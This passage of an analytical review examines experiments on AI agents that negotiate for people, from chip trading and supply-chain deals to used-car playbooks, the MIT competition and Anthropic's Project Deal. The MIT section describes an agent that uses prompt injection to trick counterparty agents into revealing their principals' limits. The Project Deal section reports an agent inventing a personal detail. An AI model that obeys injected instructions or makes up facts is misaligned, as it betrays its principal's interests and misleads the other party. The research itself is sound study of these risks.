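A swap that is even in chips can be very uneven in value. If B valued blue at $0.55 instead of $0.90, trading four green chips for four blue would still earn A $1.20 but would earn B only $0.20. The Bayesian agents' accepted proposals were also nearly even in chips, yet they earned the proposer more than two and a half times as much as people's did. Qian and colleagues interpret people's even swaps as a fairness norm. Players can't see each other's values, so an even number of chips may be the only fairness they can aim for, but it doesn't show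 how evenly they shared the gains.

An even swap may also be the easiest offer to think of. When Qian and colleagues tried two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, about 90% of the proposals were to swap one chip for one chip. They attribute this to the models' tendency to give low-effort, formulaic answers, and it isn't evidence that the models care about fairness. People made larger trades, but some may have chosen equal numbers of chips for a similar reason.

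Fairness probably influenced some of the players' proposals, though it's hard to say how many. When describing their strategies, many players mentioned fairness and cooperation, but 112 answers described maximising profit and only 56 described collaborating. On a scale from 1 (highly competitive) to 10 (highly collaborative), players rated themselves between 5 and 6 on average.

### Advisor, Coach and Delegate

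Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, used the chip game to study people who could get help from an AI while they played. Their 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, each played three games with a different kind of help:

- The Advisor recommended a proposal or an answer to someone else's proposal, with its reasons. The player could send the recommendation as it was, change it or ignore it.
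- The Coach waited until the player had drafted a move and then commented on it.
- The Delegate made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but could not stop or change what it did.

Everyone in a group had the same kind of help in a given game, and each group played the three games in random order. On every turn, players chose whether to use the help or act alone. Nobody could see whether the others were using it.

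All three kinds of help used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the small models that had done badly in the earlier tests. With a different prompt, groups made up only of these agents reached 59.5% of the Pareto bound in simulations. Zhu and colleagues put the average for the earlier groups of people at 53.7% and call their agent superhuman, but its lead was modest and the Bayesian agents had done much better.

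| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Proposals made with it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Answers to proposals made with it | 29% | 27% | 26% |
| Proposals that led to a trade | 44% | 51% | 48% |
| Combined gain per trade | $2.94 | $2.82 | $3.20 |
| Group's estimated share of the Pareto bound | 54% | 56% | 62% |

The remaining 21% of participants would rather have had no help. People who chose the Advisor often said that it was effective and left them in control, while people who chose the Delegate liked having less to think about. Groups did best with the Delegate, although more than twice as many people preferred the Advisor.

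People may not have known that they were choosing to earn less, because Zhu and colleagues did not tell them how good the AI was. Someone who has never seen an agent bargain has good reason to want a veto, and people who trusted AI more before the game also used it more. Zhu and colleagues favour another explanation, algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than people do. Earlier research found that people become more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output.

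### How strong the evidence for the Delegate is

In Delegate games, groups gained 8.4 percentage points more of the Pareto bound than the earlier groups of people. If the Delegate made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of help with the same baseline, which made it more likely that at least one comparison would show a large gap by chance. The standard correction for this raises the figure to 10%, above the usual 5% cut-off. The differences for the Advisor (0.6 points) and the Coach (2.6 points) were well within the range expected by chance.

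Zhu and colleagues also report a gain of 2.8 points per player and treat its agreement with the group figure as support. However, a group's gain is the sum of its three players' gains, so the per-player figure is the same effect divided by three.

The baseline is another weakness, because its participants came from an earlier experiment and may have differed from the later group in unmeasured ways. Comparisons among the three kinds of help are more reliable, because the same people used all of them. The Delegate was an estimated 8 points or so ahead of the Advisor and 6 ahead of the Coach. But these comparisons may also be skewed, since someone who saw the Delegate propose large trades in the first game may have copied it in later ones.

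All these figures measure the effect of having AI help available, rather than of using it. In each kind of game, between 28% and 38% of participants never used the AI for a proposal. The effect of availability is more useful to someone deciding whether to offer a group such a tool, since people in the group will also be free to ignore it, but a person deciding whether to use a Delegate would want to know the effect of using it.

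To estimate the effect of using the Delegate, Zhu and colleagues divide the individual gain of 2.8 points by the share of participants who used it for at least one proposal (64.6%) and get 4.3 points. This calculation is valid only if players who never used the Delegate gained nothing from its presence. But they suspect that those players did gain, and they acknowledge that their estimate mixes the benefit of a player's own Delegate with the benefit of other people's. After correction, this estimate is not statistically significant either.

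### Did people edit away good advice?

The same model powered all three kinds of help, so Zhu and colleagues look for an explanation of the different results in how people used its suggestions. They describe a "human filter," in which people make good proposals more cautious before anyone else sees them.

People often overrode the AI. They made about half of their proposals without it, and these involved around 10 chips, compared with 12 or 13 when they had help. Larger trades usually create more surplus. When players asked the Advisor for a proposal, they changed 29% of its suggestions, making the trade smaller in about half of those cases and larger in 37%. The Coach had less influence. Only 31% of its users changed their proposal after reading its comments, and when answering someone else's proposal, they kept their first decision 96% of the time.

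Editing can't explain much of the gap between the Advisor and the Delegate, though. Players left 71% of the Advisor's proposals unchanged, and their edits removed an average of only 0.58 chips. Proposals made with the AI led to 158 trades in Advisor games, with an average combined gain of $3.20, and 160 trades in Delegate games, with an average combined gain of $3.29. The Advisor's proposals, after any edits, were therefore about as valuable as the Delegate's.

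The larger difference was in trades that people proposed without help. Advisor games had 157 of these, worth $2.68 each, and Delegate games had 186, worth $3.11 each. Multiplying the number of trades by their value shows that they account for nearly 90% of the Delegate's advantage over the Advisor.

The other players may have found some of the Advisor's proposals less attractive. Participants used it for roughly 400 of their 729 proposals. About 40% of the proposals made with it led to a trade, compared with 48% of those people made alone in the same games. Larger proposals create more surplus if someone accepts them, but none if everyone refuses.

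### Gains for people who used no help

Zhu and colleagues think that the Delegate improved the whole market. If one player's agent proposes better trades, the others can accept them, and everyone may end up with chips that are easier to trade. In Delegate games, players who used no AI for their proposals gained 21.8% of their group's Pareto bound, compared with 17.9% for players in the earlier groups, a relative increase that Zhu and colleagues put at 21.6%. Players who used the Delegate in the same games gained slightly less, at 20.1%.

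This would ease a common worry about fairness, that agents will exploit anyone who bargains without one. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the increase is not statistically significant (p = 0.054 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.16 after).

A second problem is that participants chose whether to use the AI. Good bargainers may have felt less need to hand their moves to a Delegate, in which case the players who went without it would have done well anyway. The Advisor games make this more plausible. AI-assisted proposals led to almost as many trades there as in the Delegate games, and those trades were almost as valuable, but players who ignored the Advisor did no better than the earlier players. A player's gains also did not clearly rise with the number of AI proposals the other two made.

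Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing at random which players must use a Delegate, then comparing the other players with players in groups without one. Zhu and colleagues mostly report combined gains, which would be the same whether the two parties to a trade split them evenly or one took nearly everything. They recommend that later experiments measure how evenly payouts are spread.

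The results may also have depended on participants being unable to tell when they were dealing with an AI. They could not treat it worse than they would a person, as people did with ChatGPT in the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues. If players also treated an openly labelled Delegate worse, some of its proposals might fail, and any benefit to the other players would shrink.

### What the payoff leaves out

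Counting every departure from the AI's advice as a loss assumes that people want only money. The chip game rewards only money, but its players may have other preferences. Someone who changes the AI's hard bargain into an even swap may think the AI's offer was greedy. Outside the laboratory, an even offer can also earn trust that helps in later dealings, whereas these players were strangers represented by animal avatars. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's changes may preserve relationships but give up some surplus.

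If that is right, the Delegate's higher earnings are a poor measure of its fidelity to preferences, because it would have pursued the goal that the experimenters assigned rather than what some of its users cared about. The Advisor would have represented those people better, since it let them give up some of their gains for fairness.

The edits only partly support this interpretation. Making a trade smaller doesn't make it fairer, because trading two chips for two is as even as trading four for four, but creates half the surplus. Shrinking a trade looks more like caution. A player may want to keep chips for a better offer later, and losing the chance of one was a real risk in this game. Some players may also have read the advice in a hurry, because they had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI took more than 10 of those to respond.

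An experiment could tell fairness from caution by having participants trade with computer players whose winnings go to nobody. People who edit the Advisor's proposals to be fair should then accept more of its hard bargains, while people who edit them out of caution should keep making smaller trades. Asking participants why they changed a proposal would also help.

Two other designs give people some control without asking them to approve every move. Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the agent's proposal goes ahead unless the user stops it within a set time, but they haven't tested one. In Liu's experiment, agents had to check with a simulated user before accepting prices in an "ask-first band". Both designs require less work from users than the Advisor, though a user who feels obliged to check every proposal would save little effort.

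### Newer agents in a supply-chain negotiation

The models in the two chip experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models, including the newer GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. They included no human negotiators and instead compared the agents with a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy, given what it knows and believes about the other.

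In each negotiation, a supplier and a retailer must agree on how many units the retailer will order and the total price. A unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will probably be around 80 units or around 40. The two agents take turns making offers with messages attached, for up to ten rounds.

Suppose the retailer expects demand of about 40 and orders 40 units. It will sell only about 36 on average, because demand is sometimes below 40 and the retailer can't sell more than 40 when demand is higher. Its expected revenue is about $2,160 and the units cost $1,200 to make, so the two sides have about $960 to share. A payment of $1,680 would give each side $480. At any payment above $2,160, the retailer should expect to lose money.

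In the main set of negotiations, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The rules reduced a deal's value with each round of delay, and after this reduction the agents kept only 66.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Since a round between two agents takes seconds, that loss matters only if delay is harmful for some other reason. Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test.

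The prompt told agents to reject any deal that would lose them money. The three strongest models always complied, and the three middle ones almost always did. Among the three weakest, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a deal that one side should have refused. The rate was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 36.2%, and was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the Advisor, Coach and Delegate. In about four fifths of all such deals, the retailer's agent agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. A principal using a weak model would need a separate program to check the arithmetic before closing a deal.

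The stronger models were reliable but did not bargain hard. The equilibrium strongly favours whichever side loses less from delay. When that side was the supplier, the retailer got 40% of the surplus, compared with an equilibrium share of about 13%. When it was the retailer, the retailer got 71%, compared with about 91%. All nine models split the surplus more evenly than in equilibrium, as the people in the Osaka experiment did.

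This makes the results more equal than they would be at equilibrium, but it also means the agent in the stronger position gave up money its principal wanted. Liang and Xu argue that what matters is whether agents advance their principals' interests, and equilibrium is a sensible standard for that. Comparing agents with equilibrium can't show whether they divide gains more evenly than people would, because people also depart from equilibrium.

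The split also depended on which company had made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the retailer got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A model that was strong overall was not always strong in every role. As a supplier against the other companies' best models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Two sellers with equally good products could therefore earn very different incomes because their agents run on different models, and neither would be able to tell why from any single deal.

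When copies of GPT-5-mini bargained with each other, the retailer got 42% of the surplus if they could exchange messages and 51% if they could only send numbers. Players in the chip game could make offers but not discuss them, so its results may not carry over to a negotiation in which an agent can argue for its price.

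## Used-car bargaining through agents that people instructed themselves

In the chip and supply-chain games, researchers wrote the agents' instructions, so agents using the same model had much the same aims and tactics. People who write their own instructions may get very different results from the same model. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra tested this with negotiations over a used car. They also had people bargain over the same car themselves.

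### One car and $4,000 to divide

The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles and no reported accidents. The seller could trade it in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so both would gain from any price in between. At $19,500, the seller gains $1,500 and the buyer $2,500. At $20,000, each gains $2,000. The two gains always add up to $4,000, so unlike the chip traders, these bargainers could not improve a deal for both sides. They could only divide the $4,000, or lose it by failing to agree.

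Participants who used agents wrote two "strategic playbooks," one for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's. Imas and colleagues showed participants good and bad examples and asked for instructions that would work in a variety of situations. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their playbooks. Their bonus was the average of what their two agents gained, divided by 1,000. For example, someone whose agents both settled at $19,500 would have gained $1,500 as a seller and $2,500 as a buyer, an average of $2,000, for a $2 bonus.

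In the human condition, participants had the same facts and general instructions, but each took only one role. They bargained with another participant in real time over several rounds of offers, and their bonus also depended on their surplus.

Because these preferences were induced, participants' own tastes and attitudes to risk should not affect what they wanted from the deal. The design therefore tests how well people can get an agent to pursue a goal they already know.

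### The spread of outcomes

Imas and colleagues found that the agents' results were, if anything, more spread out than those of people bargaining directly, although one might expect agents running on the same model to produce more similar results. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the study by eLLMo, reports 16.5% more variance among the agents' results, with 299 participants in the agent condition and 304 in the human one. eLLMo sells simulated customers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that prompts strongly affect how agents behave.

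Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so 16.5% more variance puts results only about 8% further from the mean in dollars (√1.165 ≈ 1.08). The difference could also be due to chance. If the 304 people formed 152 pairs and their results were roughly bell-shaped, a variance calculated from those results would typically be off by 11 or 12%. It is safer to conclude that agents did not make the results much more alike.

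The agents' results bunched at two points, zero gain and an even split. According to eLLMo, about 14% of the agents' deals were even splits, compared with 35% of people's. The company suggests that agents had no reason to aim for an even split unless the playbook mentioned it. Some of the people who settled at $20,000 may have picked it because it was an obvious round number, halfway between the two values they had in front of them. But splitting the difference limits how badly either side can do, whatever the motive.

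A party can gain nothing because the agents fail to agree, which wastes the whole $4,000 surplus, or because its own agent gives nearly all of the surplus to the other side. eLLMo mentions a "meaningful share" of negotiations in which the seller got almost none of the surplus, so such concessions probably explain part of the peak at zero. A seller's agent told only to refuse anything below $18,000 could reasonably accept $18,050, although the seller would have wanted it to hold out for more.

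The fall in even splits is hard to reconcile with de Melo and colleagues' finding that people act more fairly when they set rules in advance. But the model chose the offers, so the fall may come from how it applied the playbooks rather than from people being greedier when they wrote them. Counting how many people asked for an even split in their playbooks would help separate these explanations.

### How much depends on the playbook

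A language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so even identical playbooks would produce a range of prices. To separate this kind of chance from the effect of the author, the experimenters crossed the agents, meaning that each one faced many counterparties. An agent that does well against nearly all of them probably has a better playbook. Here is a simplified example with invented prices:

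| | Buyer's agent C | Buyer's agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent A | $20,500 | $19,700 |
| Seller's agent B | $20,000 | $19,200 |

A gets $500 more than B from either buyer, and D pays $800 less than C to either seller. These two differences explain how the four prices differ. If A had instead got more than B from C but less than B from D, the cause would have been chance or the way particular agents dealt with each other.

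eLLMo reports that consistent differences of this kind explained about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus in the real negotiations. The other 27% includes chance and the effects of particular pairings.

eLLMo attributes the 73% to the people who wrote the prompts, but strictly speaking it belongs to the prompts. Each person submitted only one playbook for each role, and the same person might write a much better or worse one a week later. Experimenters could measure this by asking participants for a second playbook, much as Park and colleagues repeated their survey questions to see how consistent people were.

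According to Imas's slides about the study, participants' personal traits explained about 17% of the variation, and embeddings of their prompts (long lists of numbers that represent a text's wording and meaning) explained 63%. If all these percentages are shares of the same total, the text accounts for most of the 73%, and the measured traits account for less than a quarter of it. Two people of the same age, gender and personality could therefore still write playbooks that performed very differently.

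eLLMo also gives about 17% for traits but has no figure for embeddings, so the 63% is less certain. Both could be too high, because even irrelevant information seems to explain some variation by luck. Fifteen random facts about each of 299 people would on average appear to explain about 5% of the differences between them (15/298), and an embedding usually contains hundreds of numbers or more. The usual safeguard is to predict the results of playbooks that played no part in fitting the statistical model.

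Better models made little difference, according to the same slides. Anthropic found the opposite in Project Deal, where the model affected the results and instructions had almost no effect.

### Gender and personality

The traits included demographics, attitudes to risk and delay, negotiating experience and the "Big Five" personality dimensions, such as extraversion and agreeableness. The agents had no access to this information, so if women's agents did better or worse than men's, the difference had to come from the instructions women and men wrote, or from chance.

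According to eLLMo, women selling the car did worse than men when people bargained for themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's when agents bargained. eLLMo does not give the size of either gap. Imas and colleagues write more generally that people's gender and personality helped explain their agents' results, sometimes in the opposite direction from human bargaining.

An agent could remove a disadvantage that arises during the conversation. Someone who finds it unpleasant to refuse an offer in person may have no trouble writing "refuse anything below $20,500." Mell and colleagues found a similar effect with deception, which novice negotiators were more willing to approve when they imagined an agent doing the bargaining. But this would only close the gap between men and women. If women's agents really do come out ahead, women must also have written better seller's playbooks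 on average. With so many traits to compare, a few reversals could easily appear by chance, so the gender result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Machine fluency

"Machine fluency" is Imas and colleagues' term for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goal. They find that it varies a good deal between people and that personal characteristics partly predict it. eLLMo instead describes it as the variation that measured traits leave unexplained, about 83% of the total. That description can't be right if traits predict fluency, and the unexplained variation includes chance as well as skill.

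Earnings are also an imperfect measure of fluency. A participant who knows how to bargain may earn little because their playbook is vague, but so may one who clearly describes a poor strategy, and only the first has trouble conveying an aim to a machine. Part of the difference in earnings could also come from effort, since some people may have spent longer running simulations and fixing problems. To isolate fluency, experimenters could give everyone the same strategy to put into words, or show participants the transcripts and ask whether the agent bargained as they intended.

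Low fluency leaves people open to what the economists call specification hazard. A prompt, like an employment contract, can't cover every situation, so the agent has to fill the gaps. A company can address some of these gaps by paying a human salesperson a commission, which gives them a reason to seek higher prices even where the contract gives no instructions. A commission doesn't motivate a language model, so people have to rely on the wording of the prompt. eLLMo gives the example of a seller's agent told to "get the best deal possible," which might take this to mean avoiding conflict or closing quickly. The seller might see only the final price and never learn that the agent had misunderstood.

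In the car experiment, everyone had the same simple goal and could test their instructions first. People selling a real car would also have to tell their agents how soon they need the money and how much hassle they will accept, so the problem would probably be worse.

### What worked in the MIT competition

The largest set of negotiations between agents with human-written prompts comes from a competition that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held in 2025. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues recruited 278 participants, many of them experienced negotiators (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). The journal PNAS published the study in 2026, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

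Participants practised with agents that haggled over a lamp, then entered 254 agents in a preliminary round of haggling over a table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. Each prompt had to work in either role and in situations the participant had not seen. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario. There were 254 × 253 negotiations in the preliminary round and 3 × 197 × 196 in the final, or 180,098 in total.

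The chair negotiation was only about price, but the rental contract and job offer each covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on the issues that mattered less to them. Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the value they created for both sides, the impression they made on the counterparty and how few messages they needed.

They then had another language model rate from 0 to 100 how much each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy), and one of the researchers checked a sample. Warmer agents reached more deals and left their counterparties more satisfied. They also earned more points and created more total value in the negotiations over several issues, mainly because fewer of their negotiations failed. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents claimed less for themselves, and warmth was no longer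 significantly linked to total value. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal.

An agent can get worse terms and still earn more points on average if it closes more deals, as an example with invented success rates shows. In the final round, an agent received 500 points if a negotiation over several issues failed. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of these negotiations at an average of 1,800 points, and a cold one closes 60% at 2,100. The warm agent averages 0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × 500 = 1,670 points, and the cold one averages 0.6 × 2,100 + 0.4 × 500 = 1,460.

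Some participants wrote extreme versions of each style. MIT Sloan reports that one told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and that other agents often walked away from it. Another participant told an agent called "Therapist 2.0" to build rapport above all, and to use whatever it learned from listening to get as much value as possible. That agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value and satisfying its counterparties. Counterparties would be less pleased if they knew its instructions, so an agent's friendly manner is poor evidence that it will divide the gains fairly.

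Warmth may also help less when one side has no good alternative. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, notes that such a party may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it coldly. A ruthless agent could then most easily exploit the people who have the most to lose if the negotiation fails.

The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones, and the main analysis controlled only for warmth and dominance. Adding the same friendly sentences to a random half of the prompts would better test the effect of warmth. The scoring also rewarded making a good impression on the counterparty, while participants in the car experiment earned money only for surplus.

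The agents on the other side gave the satisfaction scores by answering a questionnaire about the fairness of the process, the relationship and the terms. These ratings show how a language model responds to friendly text, and they are not perceived fairness in the ordinary sense, because no person was affected by the deals. In a separate part of the competition, people bargained against some of the agents, and their ratings correlated moderately with the agents' ratings (between 0.5 and 0.6). No people bargained with each other in these scenarios, so the competition can't show whether delegating made negotiations more or less fair.

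### A new unfairness or an old one

Persuasive or patient sellers have long got better prices. In the car experiment, the overall spread of results was roughly the same with agents as without them, but who did well changed, at least in the gender comparison. Someone who had learned to haggle in person could lose that advantage to someone who writes clear instructions.

Whether this makes anyone's disadvantage last longer is harder to say. A weak playbook puts its owner at a disadvantage in every deal, whereas chance differences tend to cancel out over many deals. Suppose the car's price typically varies by $1,000 around the average, and buyers' and sellers' playbooks each explain half of the 73%. Even after hundreds of sales each, sellers' average prices would typically vary by around $600 (√0.365 × $1,000). Differences between people could be just as persistent when they bargain in person,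 but the human condition can't show whether they are, because each participant bargained with only one other. A study could answer the question by having the same people bargain with many partners, sometimes directly and sometimes through agents.

People can delegate complex tasks to agents at scale, and agents compete directly with one another. Both features seem new. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that these features help set "agentic inequality" apart from earlier technological divides. The term covers disparities that arise when people have unequal access to agents or agents of unequal ability. A good human negotiator can handle only so many deals, but a car dealer with a playbook that earns $300 more per car could use it on a thousand cars and make an extra $300,000. A private buyer might use a playbook once every few years and have little chance to learn from mistakes.

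Agents can also use tactics on each other that would make no sense against a person. "Inject+Voss," one of the best agents at claiming value in the MIT competition, used prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message so that another model obeys them. MIT Sloan reports that the agent sent what looked like an official request for the counterparty to list its opening, middle and final offers, and promised that it would not see the answers. Many agents complied and so revealed their principals' limits. Vaccaro and colleagues found that counterparties rated this agent among the least satisfying to deal with. A principal could have written an excellent bargaining strategy and still lost money because they had never heard of the trick. Newer models may resist it better, but people with older or cheaper agents would remain more exposed.

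Agents may also pick up their owners' habits without explicit instructions. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, found that agents in everyday use reflected their owners' behaviour, apparently because of what they had accumulated from earlier interactions. The agents that most resembled their owners were also more likely to reveal personal information about them in public. A negotiating agent that behaves like its owner could therefore match the owner's style better but also be more likely to reveal the owner's bottom line.

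Differences in prompts are easier to fix than differences in bargaining talent, because anyone can copy a prompt. A company could also build a bargaining agent that asks users for only a few facts and limits, so their writing skill would matter less. The car experiment shows that results can depend heavily on who wrote the instructions when people write the whole strategy, but it is weaker evidence about products that supply most of the strategy for them.

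If everyone copied the same instructions for their agents, nobody would gain an advantage from them in a negotiation over a fixed $4,000. The choice of instructions would still matter, because two agents told to bargain ruthlessly might never agree on a price, and then neither the buyer nor the seller would get any of the $4,000.

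## Project Deal: a market for real goods with stronger and weaker agents

People who give their agents identical instructions can still get unequal results if the agents run on different models. Anthropic measured this effect in Project Deal, an office market it ran in December 2025 and described in April 2026. Employees traded their belongings through agents, some of which ran on a weaker model without the employees' knowledge.

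### How the market worked

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Each had $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent. Claude interviewed the volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they would like their agent to negotiate. These interviews shaped the agents' prompts.

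The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. A program picked agents at random, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They had no set procedure for bargaining, so they found partners and agreed on prices in ordinary language. Anthropic stresses that, outside an experiment, it doesn't recommend letting agents close deals without their owners' approval.

The four runs of the market took place at the same time, with the same prompts. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. In Runs B and C, each agent had an equal chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants could watch Runs A and B, but they didn't know how the two differed or which run was real. After they answered a survey, Anthropic told them Run A was the real one, and they exchanged the goods.

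In that run, more than 500 items were listed, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Since every deal has a buyer and a seller, the average person took part in about 5.4 deals.

### What the weaker model cost

Anthropic assigned models at random in Runs B and C, so people with desirable belongings were as likely to get Haiku as anyone else. If participants had picked their own models, the keenest traders might have chosen Opus, and Anthropic could not have told whether good results came from the model or the trader. Many participants also had Opus in one of these runs and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare their results with each model while their goods and instructions stayed the same.

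Opus users completed about two more deals than Haiku users (2.07, p = 0.001), a large difference given that most people made only five or six. An item was also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell if its seller had Opus, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

Opus agents got better prices too. Anthropic compared the prices of the same items across all 782 deals in the four runs and estimated that Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, while Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The gap was sometimes much larger. One participant's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders, while Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35.

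The stronger model's price advantage of about $2.50 per sale was 12 or 13% of the average price of $20.05. It was roughly a fifth of the median price of $12, but the average is a fairer comparison because a few expensive items can raise the average gap. A Haiku user who made five deals would have lost about $13 on prices and missed out on two more deals.

The price estimates are less certain than the number of deals because they include only items that sold. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, part of the price gap comes from better searching rather than better haggling, though the owner benefits either way.

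Most of the gain from better prices came at the other side's expense. If both sides of a sale moved from Haiku to Opus, the seller's extra $2.68 and the buyer's saving of $2.45 would nearly cancel out, raising the price by only 23 cents. A stronger model therefore improves a person's prices most when other people don't have it. Giving everyone Opus also showed no sign of increasing trade. The real run, where everyone had it, had 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of 196 across all four runs.

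### Whether people noticed

Anthropic concludes that Haiku users did not notice their disadvantage. Its main evidence is that fairness ratings were nearly identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Participants' satisfaction with deals was 0.2 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.378).

The fairness ratings are weak evidence on this point. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), so a deal rated 2 and another rated 6 would average 4, the midpoint, even though both were unfair. A seller may also realise that they sold something cheaply and still think the deal was fair, especially if the buyer is a colleague and the difference is $2.

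Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales they would have ended up with, which is a more direct test. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. If people ranked the two at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345).

But a survey of 28 people is too small to show reliably that users had no preference. At least 20 of them would have to agree for the result to pass the usual 5% significance test. If 60% of all users preferred what Opus got them, a survey of this size would pass that test only about 15% of the time. The true share could be between roughly 40% and nearly 80%, so the survey can't show whether people noticed a difference.

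Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because people were ranking goods as well as prices. Someone might prefer the Haiku bundle because it included a book they wanted.

Outside an experiment, people would see only one outcome instead of four, so they would have less chance of noticing such losses. It is therefore plausible that the losses would go unnoticed, but this reasoning supports that conclusion more than the survey does.

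### The second snowboard

In the real run, one participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned. The agent had judged the person's taste very well from a short interview. If an experimenter had asked them to rank the goods on sale, they might both have put the snowboard near the top. But the participant had little to gain from a second one, and the agent apparently didn't know about the first.

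Every agent in that run used Opus, so a stronger model did not prevent the mistake. This fits Shahidi and colleagues' point that a better model still lacks any information the person left out. A rule that the agent must ask before spending above a set amount, like the ask-first band in Liu's experiment, would probably have caught the mistake with a single message.

The agents were better at following explicit requests. One participant wanted an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck," and it did so across listings. Another told their agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls.

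However, an agent could make up details. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one agent explained a delay by writing that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a person chatting online. Nobody was harmed, but in a more serious negotiation the other side could mistake a made-up detail for a fact about the person the agent represents.

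Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, and they traded cheap goods with colleagues they had reason to treat well. Anthropic also says it did not make the market especially competitive. Strangers or businesses with more money at stake might try harder to exploit a weak agent.

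Project Deal had no human-run market for comparison, so it is also unclear whether even Haiku users were worse off than they would have been without an agent. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bike is still better off than if they had never advertised it.

### Why instructions seemed not to matter

Anthropic found no detectable benefit from telling an agent to bargain hard. Claude read the interviews and classified each participant's instructions as aggressive or not. Aggressive sellers were not detectably more likely to sell their items. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the advantage shrank to around $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

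This seems to contradict the used-car study, in which Imas and colleagues conclude that who designs an agent matters as much as, and often more than, the information or code that agents share. Anthropic acknowledges the tension, but the two experiments varied different things. Participants in the car study wrote a whole strategy for each role and could test it before submitting. In Project Deal, people answered Claude's questions, and Anthropic then compared only two broad styles of bargaining. Two prompts for tough bargaining can still differ in when to make the first offer, how fast to concede and when to walk away.

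Anthropic's analysis also controls for the asking price, which is one of the most important instructions a seller can give. If a high asking price helped an aggressive seller earn more, the analysis attributes that gain to the price rather than to the instructions. This is reasonable because people with better goods will ask for more, but it means the result applies to bargaining style and not to everything a person tells an agent. Notes from a talk about the car study by Imas and colleagues describe prompts that only set price limits as bad and prompts with a rich set of instructions as good. Project Deal's short interview about goods, prices and tone may have produced few of the richer prompts.

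Participants also had different aims. Everyone in the car study earned a bonus that depended only on surplus, so the better prompt was the one that earned more. In Project Deal, one participant explained that the buyers and sellers would be coworkers and that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." An agent that followed this request might earn less while doing exactly what its owner wanted.

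The market was also too small to rule out a useful effect from aggressive instructions. Based on the p-value for aggressive buyers (0.778), the true effect could be anywhere from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more. That range includes larger savings than the $2.45 buyers gained from having Opus. Anthropic could measure the effect of the model more precisely because it assigned models at random and, for many people, could compare the same person's results under different models. But people chose their own style of instructions, and those who wanted aggressive agents may have differed from the rest in what they owned or wanted. In the car study, each agent negotiated over the same $4,000 with many counterparties, so its results show much more clearly how good its prompt was.

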